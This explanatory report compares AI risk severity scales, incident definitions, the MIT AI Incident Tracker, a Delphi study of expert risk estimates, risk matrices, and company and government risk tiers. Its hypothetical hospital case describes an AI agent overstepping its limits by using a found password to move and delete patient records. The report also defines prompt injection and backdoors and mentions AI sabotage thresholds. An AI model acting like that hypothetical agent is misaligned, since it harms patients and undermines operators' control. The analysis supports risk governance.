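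Any existential threat with a probability above 0.0001 scores 10 on Dorigo's index, and a less probable one still scores 9. Medium-severity threats score from 4 to 8, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction outranks a major social disruption that is almost certain. By contrast, the Torino scale would give a giant asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of impact a 0 or a 1. Someone who knew that a 10 on the Torino scale means certain global catastrophe would badly misread a 10 on Dorigo's index, which can mean a probability of one in several thousand.

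Dorigo himself called the likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and warned against using the values to allocate resources. He wanted people to argue about the numbers, and the sketch is useful for that. It would be a poor public warning system, because the public would see the 10 without the argument about it.

### Incidents, hazards and near-misses

Scales for past events avoid the problem of unknown probabilities, but their developers have to decide what counts as an event. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to actual harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. It defines a "serious" form of each, so it grades potential as well as actual harm.

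American agencies set a different threshold. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

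*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the organisation is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and then does nothing has therefore caused an incident under the US definition, but only a hazard under the OECD's.

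"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The agencies count an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They do the same if it results from a backdoor, in which somebody has secretly trained the model to misbehave when a certain signal appears. They also exclude ordinary misuse, such as a criminal telling an agent to steal money. The National Law Review summarizes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

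An invented case shows how much a severity rating depends on these definitions. A group of three hospitals uses an AI agent to manage its computer storage. Staff ask the agent to cut costs and forbid it to touch patient records. The agent finds a password in an old file, copies the records of 60,000 patients to a cheaper server that anyone can access, and deletes the originals. The hospitals cannot function for two days. Four patients are seriously injured because their treatment is late, but nobody dies, and the recovery costs $4 million.

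| Version of the event | OECD | US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts as described | Incident | Control incident |
| An engineer stops the agent after it has used the password but before it moves any records | Hazard | Control incident |
| The agent tries the password, which has expired | Hazard | Near-miss |
| The agent acts as described, but because of a hacker's hidden command | Incident | Cybersecurity incident, outside the new definition |

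The first and last rows describe the same injuries and financial costs. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the definition's exclusion of prompt injection and backdoors a blind spot. That criticism is fair if people use the definition to count the harm AI agents do, because the count would leave out the hacked hospital. But the agencies had a narrower purpose, and it makes sense to investigate the two kinds of incident separately because they need different fixes. A developer whose agent ignores its limits has to retrain or contain it, while one whose agent obeyed a hacker has to keep hackers' commands away from it. NIST also plans guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, according to MeriTalk, and may add a part on misuse and malfunction.

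The agencies ask organisations to establish "severity scoring" for control incidents and near-misses. They say the score could depend on the agent's actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, but leave a common scoring method to future work. Until there is one, two laboratories could give identical escapes different scores. Participants in a NIST workshop discussed the need for consistent terms when classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

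### Grading harm by category

The most developed public scale for AI incidents grew out of work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An early version, preserved as the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, gave each incident one overall severity rating. It lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. In 2023, CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* offered a more careful way to identify kinds of harm, but left their severity and spread to future versions.

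The researcher Simon Mylius developed a severity scale with quantifiable criteria. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model applies the scale to reports in the public AI Incident Database. The model first summarises an incident and identifies the harms. It then rates their severity in a separate step, using only structured facts about them, because commentary in news reports had led to mistakes. Early spot checks still suggested that the model's ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about a fifth of incidents.

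The scale is now part of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which has classified 1,600 incidents, according to its *How is AI harming us?* page. The scale has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An incident gets a separate level for each kind of harm. There were ten kinds at first, and the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

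The hospital case shows how the grading works. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) adapted the thresholds below from the work of CSET and Mylius for a table in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The table covers the original ten kinds of harm, and its thresholds may differ in places from the tracker's.

| Kind of harm | Criterion that fits the hospital case | Level |
|---|---|---|
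| Physical harm | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 2, minor |
| Infrastructure | Critical service failure, such as hospitals unable to function | 3, substantial |
| Property damage | Less than $10,000 | 1, negligible |
| Financial loss | $1 million to $100 million | 3, substantial |
| Environment | No damage | 1, negligible |
| Toxic or malicious content | None | 1, negligible |
| Differential treatment | None | 1, negligible |
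| Human and civil rights | No impact, or minor inconvenience | 1, negligible |
| Democratic norms | No impact | 1, negligible |
| Privacy | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people | 3, substantial |

Most of these are easy to grade, but graders could disagree about human and civil rights. A grader who regarded hospital care as a right might choose the next level up, which requires "significant to severe restrictions" that affect thousands of people.

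The physical harm rating is more troubling. Four people have serious, perhaps permanent, injuries, and this harm is officially rated "minor". A journalist could accurately report that the incident caused minor physical harm, and almost every reader would misunderstand. If one of the four had died, the rating would rise to "substantial" and stay there until deaths reached 100. Publishing the criterion with the word, as in "minor (injuries, no deaths)", would be safer, much as a dual format gives a probability word with its percentages.

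Ten ratings are a lot for a minister to read, so there will be pressure to combine them. Their average here is 1.7, which is below "minor", even though the event shut three hospitals. If the case caused no harm of the three kinds that the tracker added, the average would fall to about 1.5, although nothing about the event had changed. Taking the highest level, as INES does, gives a 3 in both cases. That is a better summary, though it doesn't show whether the 3 stands for loss of money or loss of life.

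Mylius does not claim that levels in different columns are equivalent, and Saeri and colleagues' table illustrates why. In that table, "substantial" ends at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. "Severe" ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Anyone who treats a "severe" financial loss as equal to "severe" physical harm is accepting something like these figures as the price of a life, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

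The steps within a column are also uneven. Most of the money thresholds rise by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of ten between INES levels. The death thresholds rise from 1 to 100, then to a million between "substantial" and "severe", so an incident that kills 200 people gets the same level as one that kills 900,000.

The tracker doesn't record harms that fall outside its columns. Because it rates individual incidents, it also misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. It classes an incident with no reported harm as "negligible". If only the luck of an expired password had stopped the agent, the hospital case would get a 1 in every column, the same as if the agent had done its job badly but harmlessly. INES avoids this problem by grading the failure of safety systems separately. An AI scale could do the same by recording how many safeguards failed and what finally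 stopped the agent.

### What 272 experts did with the scale

Saeri and colleagues used their table to grade harms that have not happened yet. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

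The study covered 24 risks over five years. The question, which MIT FutureTech published, asked how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm. The experts divided 100 points among the five levels, so someone could put 40 on "substantial" and 15 on "catastrophic". This is better than asking for one level, because an expert who expects moderate harm but fears a disaster can express both. The experts divided the points once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments.

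| Risk, under business as usual | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI "race" | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, five still did. The chance fell to about 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and it stayed at 5 per cent or more for all 24 risks.

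These numbers are startling, but an outcome counts as "catastrophic" if it involves more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, a "total surveillance state" or "authoritarian lock-in". The 21.5 per cent covers all of these outcomes, and the study cannot show how much of it comes from deaths and how much from money or politics. US agencies commonly value a life at over $10 million when assessing safety rules. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore give a high probability of "catastrophe" while thinking mainly of expensive cybercrime.

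Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion because they noticed in testing that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The experts also didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, and adding up their estimates for the 18 risks wouldn't give it, because the risks overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The sample may also overrepresent people who worry about AI, since they are more likely to study its risks and to volunteer for a survey about them.

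The mean scores are less informative than the probabilities. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean score of 3.49, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were noticeably more likely to lead to catastrophe. Averaging the levels treats the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as equal to the step from "negligible" to "minor", which hides the outcomes that matter most.

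The experts also named the three risks that concerned them most, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 on this measure but only twentieth by severity. The difference may come partly from experts choosing risks outside their own field, but the table may also have missed harms they cared about, since none of its ten columns covers psychological harm or emotional dependence. The table fits AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems can themselves be harmed, even less well, because no column covers harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues therefore left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores to mean that the issue is unimportant.

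### Multiplying ranks

Organisations often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Many number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply them, so that a 2 for likelihood and a 5 for severity make 10. These numbers are ranks, not probabilities or amounts of harm, so multiplying them does not give the expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

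The examples below use Dorigo's five likelihood bands and the financial thresholds from the Delphi study. The events are invented.

| Event | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a payment network | 0.1% (rank 2) | $100 billion (rank 5) | 10 | $100 million |
| Billing error by a company's chatbot | 80% (rank 5) | $100,000 (rank 2) | 10 | $80,000 |
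| Failure of a hospital's AI agent | 5% (rank 3) | $50 million (rank 3) | 9 | $2.5 million |

The payment attack and the billing error get the same score, because 2 times 5 equals 5 times 2, but the expected loss from the attack is more than a thousand times larger. The hospital failure scores lower than the billing error, although its expected loss is about thirty times as large. Going by these scores, an official who could afford to address only two of the three risks would rank the hospital failure last and might spend the money on the chatbot's billing error instead.

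In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because each cell covers such a wide range. More seriously, he showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when common risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox was writing about risk management in general, but many AI risks follow this pattern. Chatbot errors happen daily and usually do little harm, while the disasters that worry governments are rare or have never happened.

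Better-designed levels would remove part of the problem. If every step on both scales were tenfold, as INES's designers intended for theirs, each step up in likelihood or severity would multiply the expected harm by ten, and officials could compare risks by adding the ranks. Ranks of 2 and 5, in either order, would represent the same expected harm as ranks of 3 and 4. Multiplying the ranks would still be wrong, since it gives 10 for the first pair and 12 for the second. But the Delphi study's levels for deaths are far from tenfold, and nobody knows what would make "violations of democratic norms" ten times as bad.

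If no one can supply credible numbers, another option is to use only the order of the severity levels. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *AI Harmonics*, arguing that numerical severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, partly because people give the same incident different scores. They sorted harms from a public incident repository by type and severity, then calculated how each type was distributed across the levels. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention. The order of the categories stayed the same when they changed the number of annotations, and it was stable when they added errors to the ratings.

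Comparing types of harm by the share of their incidents that reach each severity level avoids multiplying a guess about likelihood by a guess about severity. It works well when one type has a larger share of its incidents than another at level 2 or above, at level 3 or above, and so on up the scale. The comparison then holds however much worse each level is than the one below it.

The method is less convincing when the distributions cross. Vei and colleagues reduce each distribution to a single score, which they compare with an older measure, the Criticality Index, which is essentially an average of ranks. They explain that their score is a linear transformation of that index when the data are purely ranked. Averaging again assumes equal steps between levels. Ten incidents at level 3 have the same average as five at level 1 and five at level 5, but on the Delphi study's scale for physical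 harm, the first group could involve at most 990 deaths and the second would involve more than five million.

The method also depends on past incidents, so a catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to the score. For such a risk, officials would do better to give separate rough ranges for likelihood and severity. Even if these ranges are too wide to rank the risk precisely, they can show that it is much more serious than a billing error.

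## Comparing the risk tiers used by AI companies and regulators

Most leading AI companies grade their models by capability and set out what they will do once a model reaches a given tier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Governments classify AI by other criteria, such as what a product is for or how much personal data it handles. Companies and governments often use the same words for their tiers, so a reader cannot assume that "high" means the same thing in two documents.

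### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plans | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current "ASL-3" protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
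| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with defences against theft by states |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Describe the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in regular reports | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
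| Automated research | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, better attacks on its own safeguards | Strong arguments covering users, insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves |

Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models, but not in its policy. A model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a weapon that might do as much harm as COVID-19.

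Anthropic originally planned a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last, and used the term for both models and safeguards. Since October 2024 the term has covered only safeguards, so the phrase "an ASL-3 model" is strictly incorrect. The current policy keeps the term for protections that Anthropic already has and no longer defines the higher levels.

The recommendations in the table's right-hand column are much more demanding than the plans in the middle one, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them on its own. The middle column summarises plans from elsewhere in the policy, so crossing a threshold may change less than an official would expect. For example, one plan for automated research is for Anthropic to get better at breaking its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-hunting programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety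 Roadmap Updates* list a version of this goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, as completed on 6 October 2026. Five weeks later the company told the US securities regulator that it had met the automated research threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

### What counts as automated research

Anthropic's research threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of it.

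Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Twice the progress means two normal years of progress in one year, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A reader who simply doubled the yearly figure would expect an 18-fold gain and declare the threshold met far too early.

Anthropic has had trouble settling this definition. In February 2026 it described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take that to mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, so in April the company specified that it meant progress. In July it added that the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Progress does not meet the threshold if AI tools only keep its pace steady when it would otherwise have halved, even though the pace is then double what it would have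 been without them.

Anthropic based its November declaration on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Some duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the research threshold. One of these duties is an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. On a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but has no released model that triggers the review. This gap may have little practical effect, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) before the declaration. But it shows how hard it is to work out what "threshold met" requires, even after reading the policy.

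### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026.

Anthropic says one company cannot control the total risk. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant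 lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards matched theirs.

Neither of these promises applies if Anthropic is level with two competitors and one of them is careless, a situation that seems quite likely. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and its competitors wouldn't all have good safeguards.

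The old pledge was weaker than it sounded because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund at first disliked the removal of the pledge, but later decided that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not follow. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

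Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it likes, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay. This is some evidence that Anthropic will slow down without a binding pledge. But a threshold is more useful to officials making plans if they know in advance how the company will respond to it, and little in the policy would have led an outsider to expect this delay.

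### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, because the model could be dangerous even before release.

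"Severe harm" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues called losses on that scale "catastrophic". California's law on frontier AI uses a far lower threshold for "catastrophic" risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the plain meaning and gives no figure.

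OpenAI has also changed what its levels measure. Its first framework, from December 2023, had four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) and scored each model both before and after safeguards, so "High" could describe the risk that remained with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and applied the upper two to capability alone. Journalists who treat "High" as a level of risk are therefore reading it much as OpenAI did before that change. The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

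Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines separate "critical capability levels" for each danger instead of one general scale. A model that reaches one of these levels may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes precautions. The company is then supposed to apply matching security measures and review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. For some levels concerning AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. Google DeepMind thus uses "critical" for the point where special precautions begin, which OpenAI calls "High".

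The companies don't track the same dangers either. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later. Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026, though these had never been a formal category. A model with expert hacking skills could therefore be rated High or Critical at OpenAI and reach a critical level at Google DeepMind without crossing any threshold written for hacking at Anthropic. If all three companies had such a model, an official who compared only the thresholds each company reported crossing might conclude that Anthropic's was the safest.

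### Legal classes in Europe, India and China

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It prohibits some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts others, including recruitment, in a "high-risk" class. Under requirements that have not yet taken effect, developers of high-risk products will have to manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that a product complies before selling it.

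The Act treats general-purpose models separately. A model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The operations count does not directly measure danger, but a regulator can check it more easily than a claim about whether a model can help novices with weapons.

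Company tiers are also gaining legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can show compliance with the European rules by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a safety framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague threshold makes that harder to determine.

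India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued audit guidelines on 4 November 2026 that apply to AI systems in every sector. Aryan (2026) reports in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* that organisations must classify each system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The factors that determine the class include how severe a security incident would be, how independently the system makes decisions, how sensitive and exposed its data are, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. CERT-In ties the depth, frequency and independence of the audit to the class, along with the amount of documentation and human oversight. Some rules apply to every class, such as reporting AI security incidents within six hours and keeping logs for 180 days.

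China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document whose second version appeared in September 2025, has five risk grades, from low to extremely serious. A system's grade depends on where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The framework combines factors that the EU treats separately, so a more capable model can raise a product's grade even when the product's purpose has not changed.

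The word "high" has at least five meanings in these documents:

| Document | Term | What it describes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | High | What a model can do in one field, such as biology | Safeguards before release |
| Anthropic's policy | Highly capable | A model past the automated research threshold | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay in limited situations |
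| EU AI Act | High-risk | The purpose of a product | Records, human oversight and checks before sale |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities | A general-purpose model that matches the most advanced ones | Testing and reduction of systemic risk |
| CERT-In guidelines | High | An organisation's AI system, judged by incidents, autonomy and data | An audit suited to that class |

### One hiring tool under every system

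Suppose a recruitment company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model. The tool reads 200,000 applications a year, ranks them and rejects the bottom 70 per cent before any person sees them. The underlying model could also give novices significant help with known biological weapons. In the table below, each of the three AI companies is treated in turn as the model's developer.

| System | What it classifies | Result |
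|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model | Past the threshold for known weapons, so it needs ASL-3 protections |
| OpenAI | The model | High in biology |
| Google DeepMind | The model | Probably at a critical capability level for weapons |
| EU rules on uses | The hiring tool | High-risk |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The model | Systemic risk, if its training passed the computing limit |
| CERT-In | The hiring tool | Probably high |
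| China's framework | The hiring tool | Probably above the lowest grade |

OpenAI rates the model "High" for risks involving biological weapons, while European law classes the hiring tool as "high-risk" because a bad hiring system can unfairly deny people jobs. A newspaper could truthfully report both labels, and readers would wrongly think they agreed. None of the company tiers measures whether the tool discriminates against women or older applicants. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company deals with other harms through its usage rules and research on social effects.

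If the recruitment company switched to a small, old model, the company tiers and the systemic-risk label would probably no longer apply, but the tool would still be high-risk in Europe. If it kept the frontier model but used it to write birthday poems, the tiers and label would still apply and the tool would no longer be high-risk. Adding a single feature can also change the European class. If the tool inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would generally fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

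The Indian result is the least certain. The tool rejects applicants by itself and holds a lot of personal data, which both suggest a high risk class. A leak of 200,000 CVs would be irreversible, but the harm from a rejection is partly reversible because the company could reconsider the applicant. Without more detailed rules for weighing these factors, two careful assessors could disagree about whether the tool is moderate, high or critical.

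### An evaluation of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

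Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. The frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company has accepted more risk than it said it would.

AI companies would gain less from copying each other in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, than in other areas. Combining their best practices would bring the score for this area to only 39 per cent, because no company yet has a good model for the others to copy. The score for governance would reach 75 per cent, because some companies already have good arrangements for deciding who is responsible.

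The scores warrant some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present in the text. They acknowledge that documents may not reflect what companies do and that scoring involves judgement. They also graded the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite. It had the old pledge but lacked the regular risk reports, so the current policy might score higher or lower.

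### The Oxford proposal

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts in 2025 to work towards common tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes classifying AI systems by expected harm and specifying in advance the safeguards each tier requires. The tiers might be "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". A developer could move a system into a lower tier by adding safeguards, which is impossible when tiers are based only on capability. If no safeguard reduced the risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not release the system.

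In their example, an 85 per cent chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 per cent chance of the first and a 5 per cent chance of the second might both be unacceptable. If the same limit on expected harm applies to both, these figures imply that the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. People can then argue about whether that range is right, which they cannot do when a framework rules out "severe" risk without giving figures.

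Caputo and colleagues would define risk tiers with numbers where they can. Cybersecurity is a promising field for this because organisations already report attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones and provide data. Where the margins of error are too wide, as they may be for loss of control over AI, experts would define tiers by scenarios, with the full disaster at the top and partial versions below it. They would base tiers on AI capabilities only as a last resort.

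Estimating expected harm also requires knowledge that AI companies lack, such as how many criminal groups want a certain weapon and what else they would need to build it. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes supply this information. They leave open who should decide how much risk is acceptable. AI companies currently make that decision for everyone else.

Campos, Murray and Papadatos worked on both the proposal and the evaluation, so the two are not independent support for numerical tiers. The evaluation predictably marks companies down for lacking what the proposal recommends.

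### Why companies avoid numbers

Caputo and colleagues explain that capability thresholds are appealing because testing whether a model can do something is relatively simple and avoids uncertain estimates of how often people will misuse the model and how much harm they will do. However, a test shows only the least a model can do, since a better-designed test might bring out more, and it doesn't account for safeguards.

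Anthropic has tried using more numbers. Its first policy called for tests with a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. A year later the company dropped the figure because the science could not support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. Explaining the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that even its verbal thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

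This is a good reason not to publish a single precise probability, but a company could still give a wide range or, as OpenAI does, name the size of harm it is trying to prevent. Anthropic's research threshold includes a figure, "double the rate of progress," but it gives neither the probability of a catastrophe nor its severity.

### The case against standard tiers now

Common tiers would let a government add up, or at least compare, the risks it is accepting from all developers. Several companies judge their own risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards slip across the industry. A fixed outside standard would make any slippage visible. Anthropic says the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

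The objection is that regulators could write the wrong tiers into law. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that these abilities didn't require its stricter safeguards at the level it had specified, and demoted the threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more tests. If a law had copied the 2023 version, developers might have spent money and staff time on a lesser danger while lawmakers worked on an amendment. For this reason, Williams and Freund want the industry to keep experimenting, and Caputo and colleagues agree that the variety of approaches has helped companies adapt risk management to AI.

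The objection is strong against fixing tests and cut-off points but much weaker against agreeing on labels, because a company can change a test without changing whether "high" describes a model, a use or the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI could write "High biological capability" and a European regulator could write "high-risk use: recruitment" without either changing a threshold. A minister who saw both labels would then know that the ratings were about different things.

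## Assigning a level when the evidence is inconclusive

Even when the labels are clear, somebody has to decide which one to give a model, and the tests often don't settle it. A model may pass three tests out of four, or score so close to a threshold that a second attempt could put it on the other side. The company then has to choose a label that it may need to change within weeks.

### From test results to a published grade

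AI companies assign the risk grades for their own models, and they run most of the tests themselves while inviting outsiders to run some. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the outside testers included SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security company. According to the model's safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were good enough for release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a similar process at Anthropic, where one team tests a model, another criticises the findings, and the officer responsible for the scaling policy receives the result, after which the chief executive "decides whatever he wants".

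Testers try to leave safeguards out when they measure capability. SecureBio tested Astra with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, and both companies also test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. When testers use the normal model, a refusal looks like a wrong answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. Astra's biology results show how much this matters:

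| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the hands-on knowledge test only because of the refusals. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be saturated, which means models now do so well on them that little can be learned from the scores. None of the four involves a novice making a weapon, which is the danger described in the High tier. OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that laboratory studies might change this classification.

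Companies also choose where to set their thresholds. Experts who took the virology test averaged 22.1 per cent. Anthropic regards any model that matches this average as notable, while OpenAI's threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 25 per cent would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a less clear-cut case. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of two long virology tasks, just above the threshold of 0.80. Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of the model, so a stricter method might have put the result below the threshold. In a test of whether the model could get dangerous DNA past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, Opus 5 succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens, but even the lower level of concern requires all 10. Anthropic admits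 that it is hard to say "with full confidence" whether a model crosses its threshold for known weapons, but it treats Opus 5 as having crossed it.

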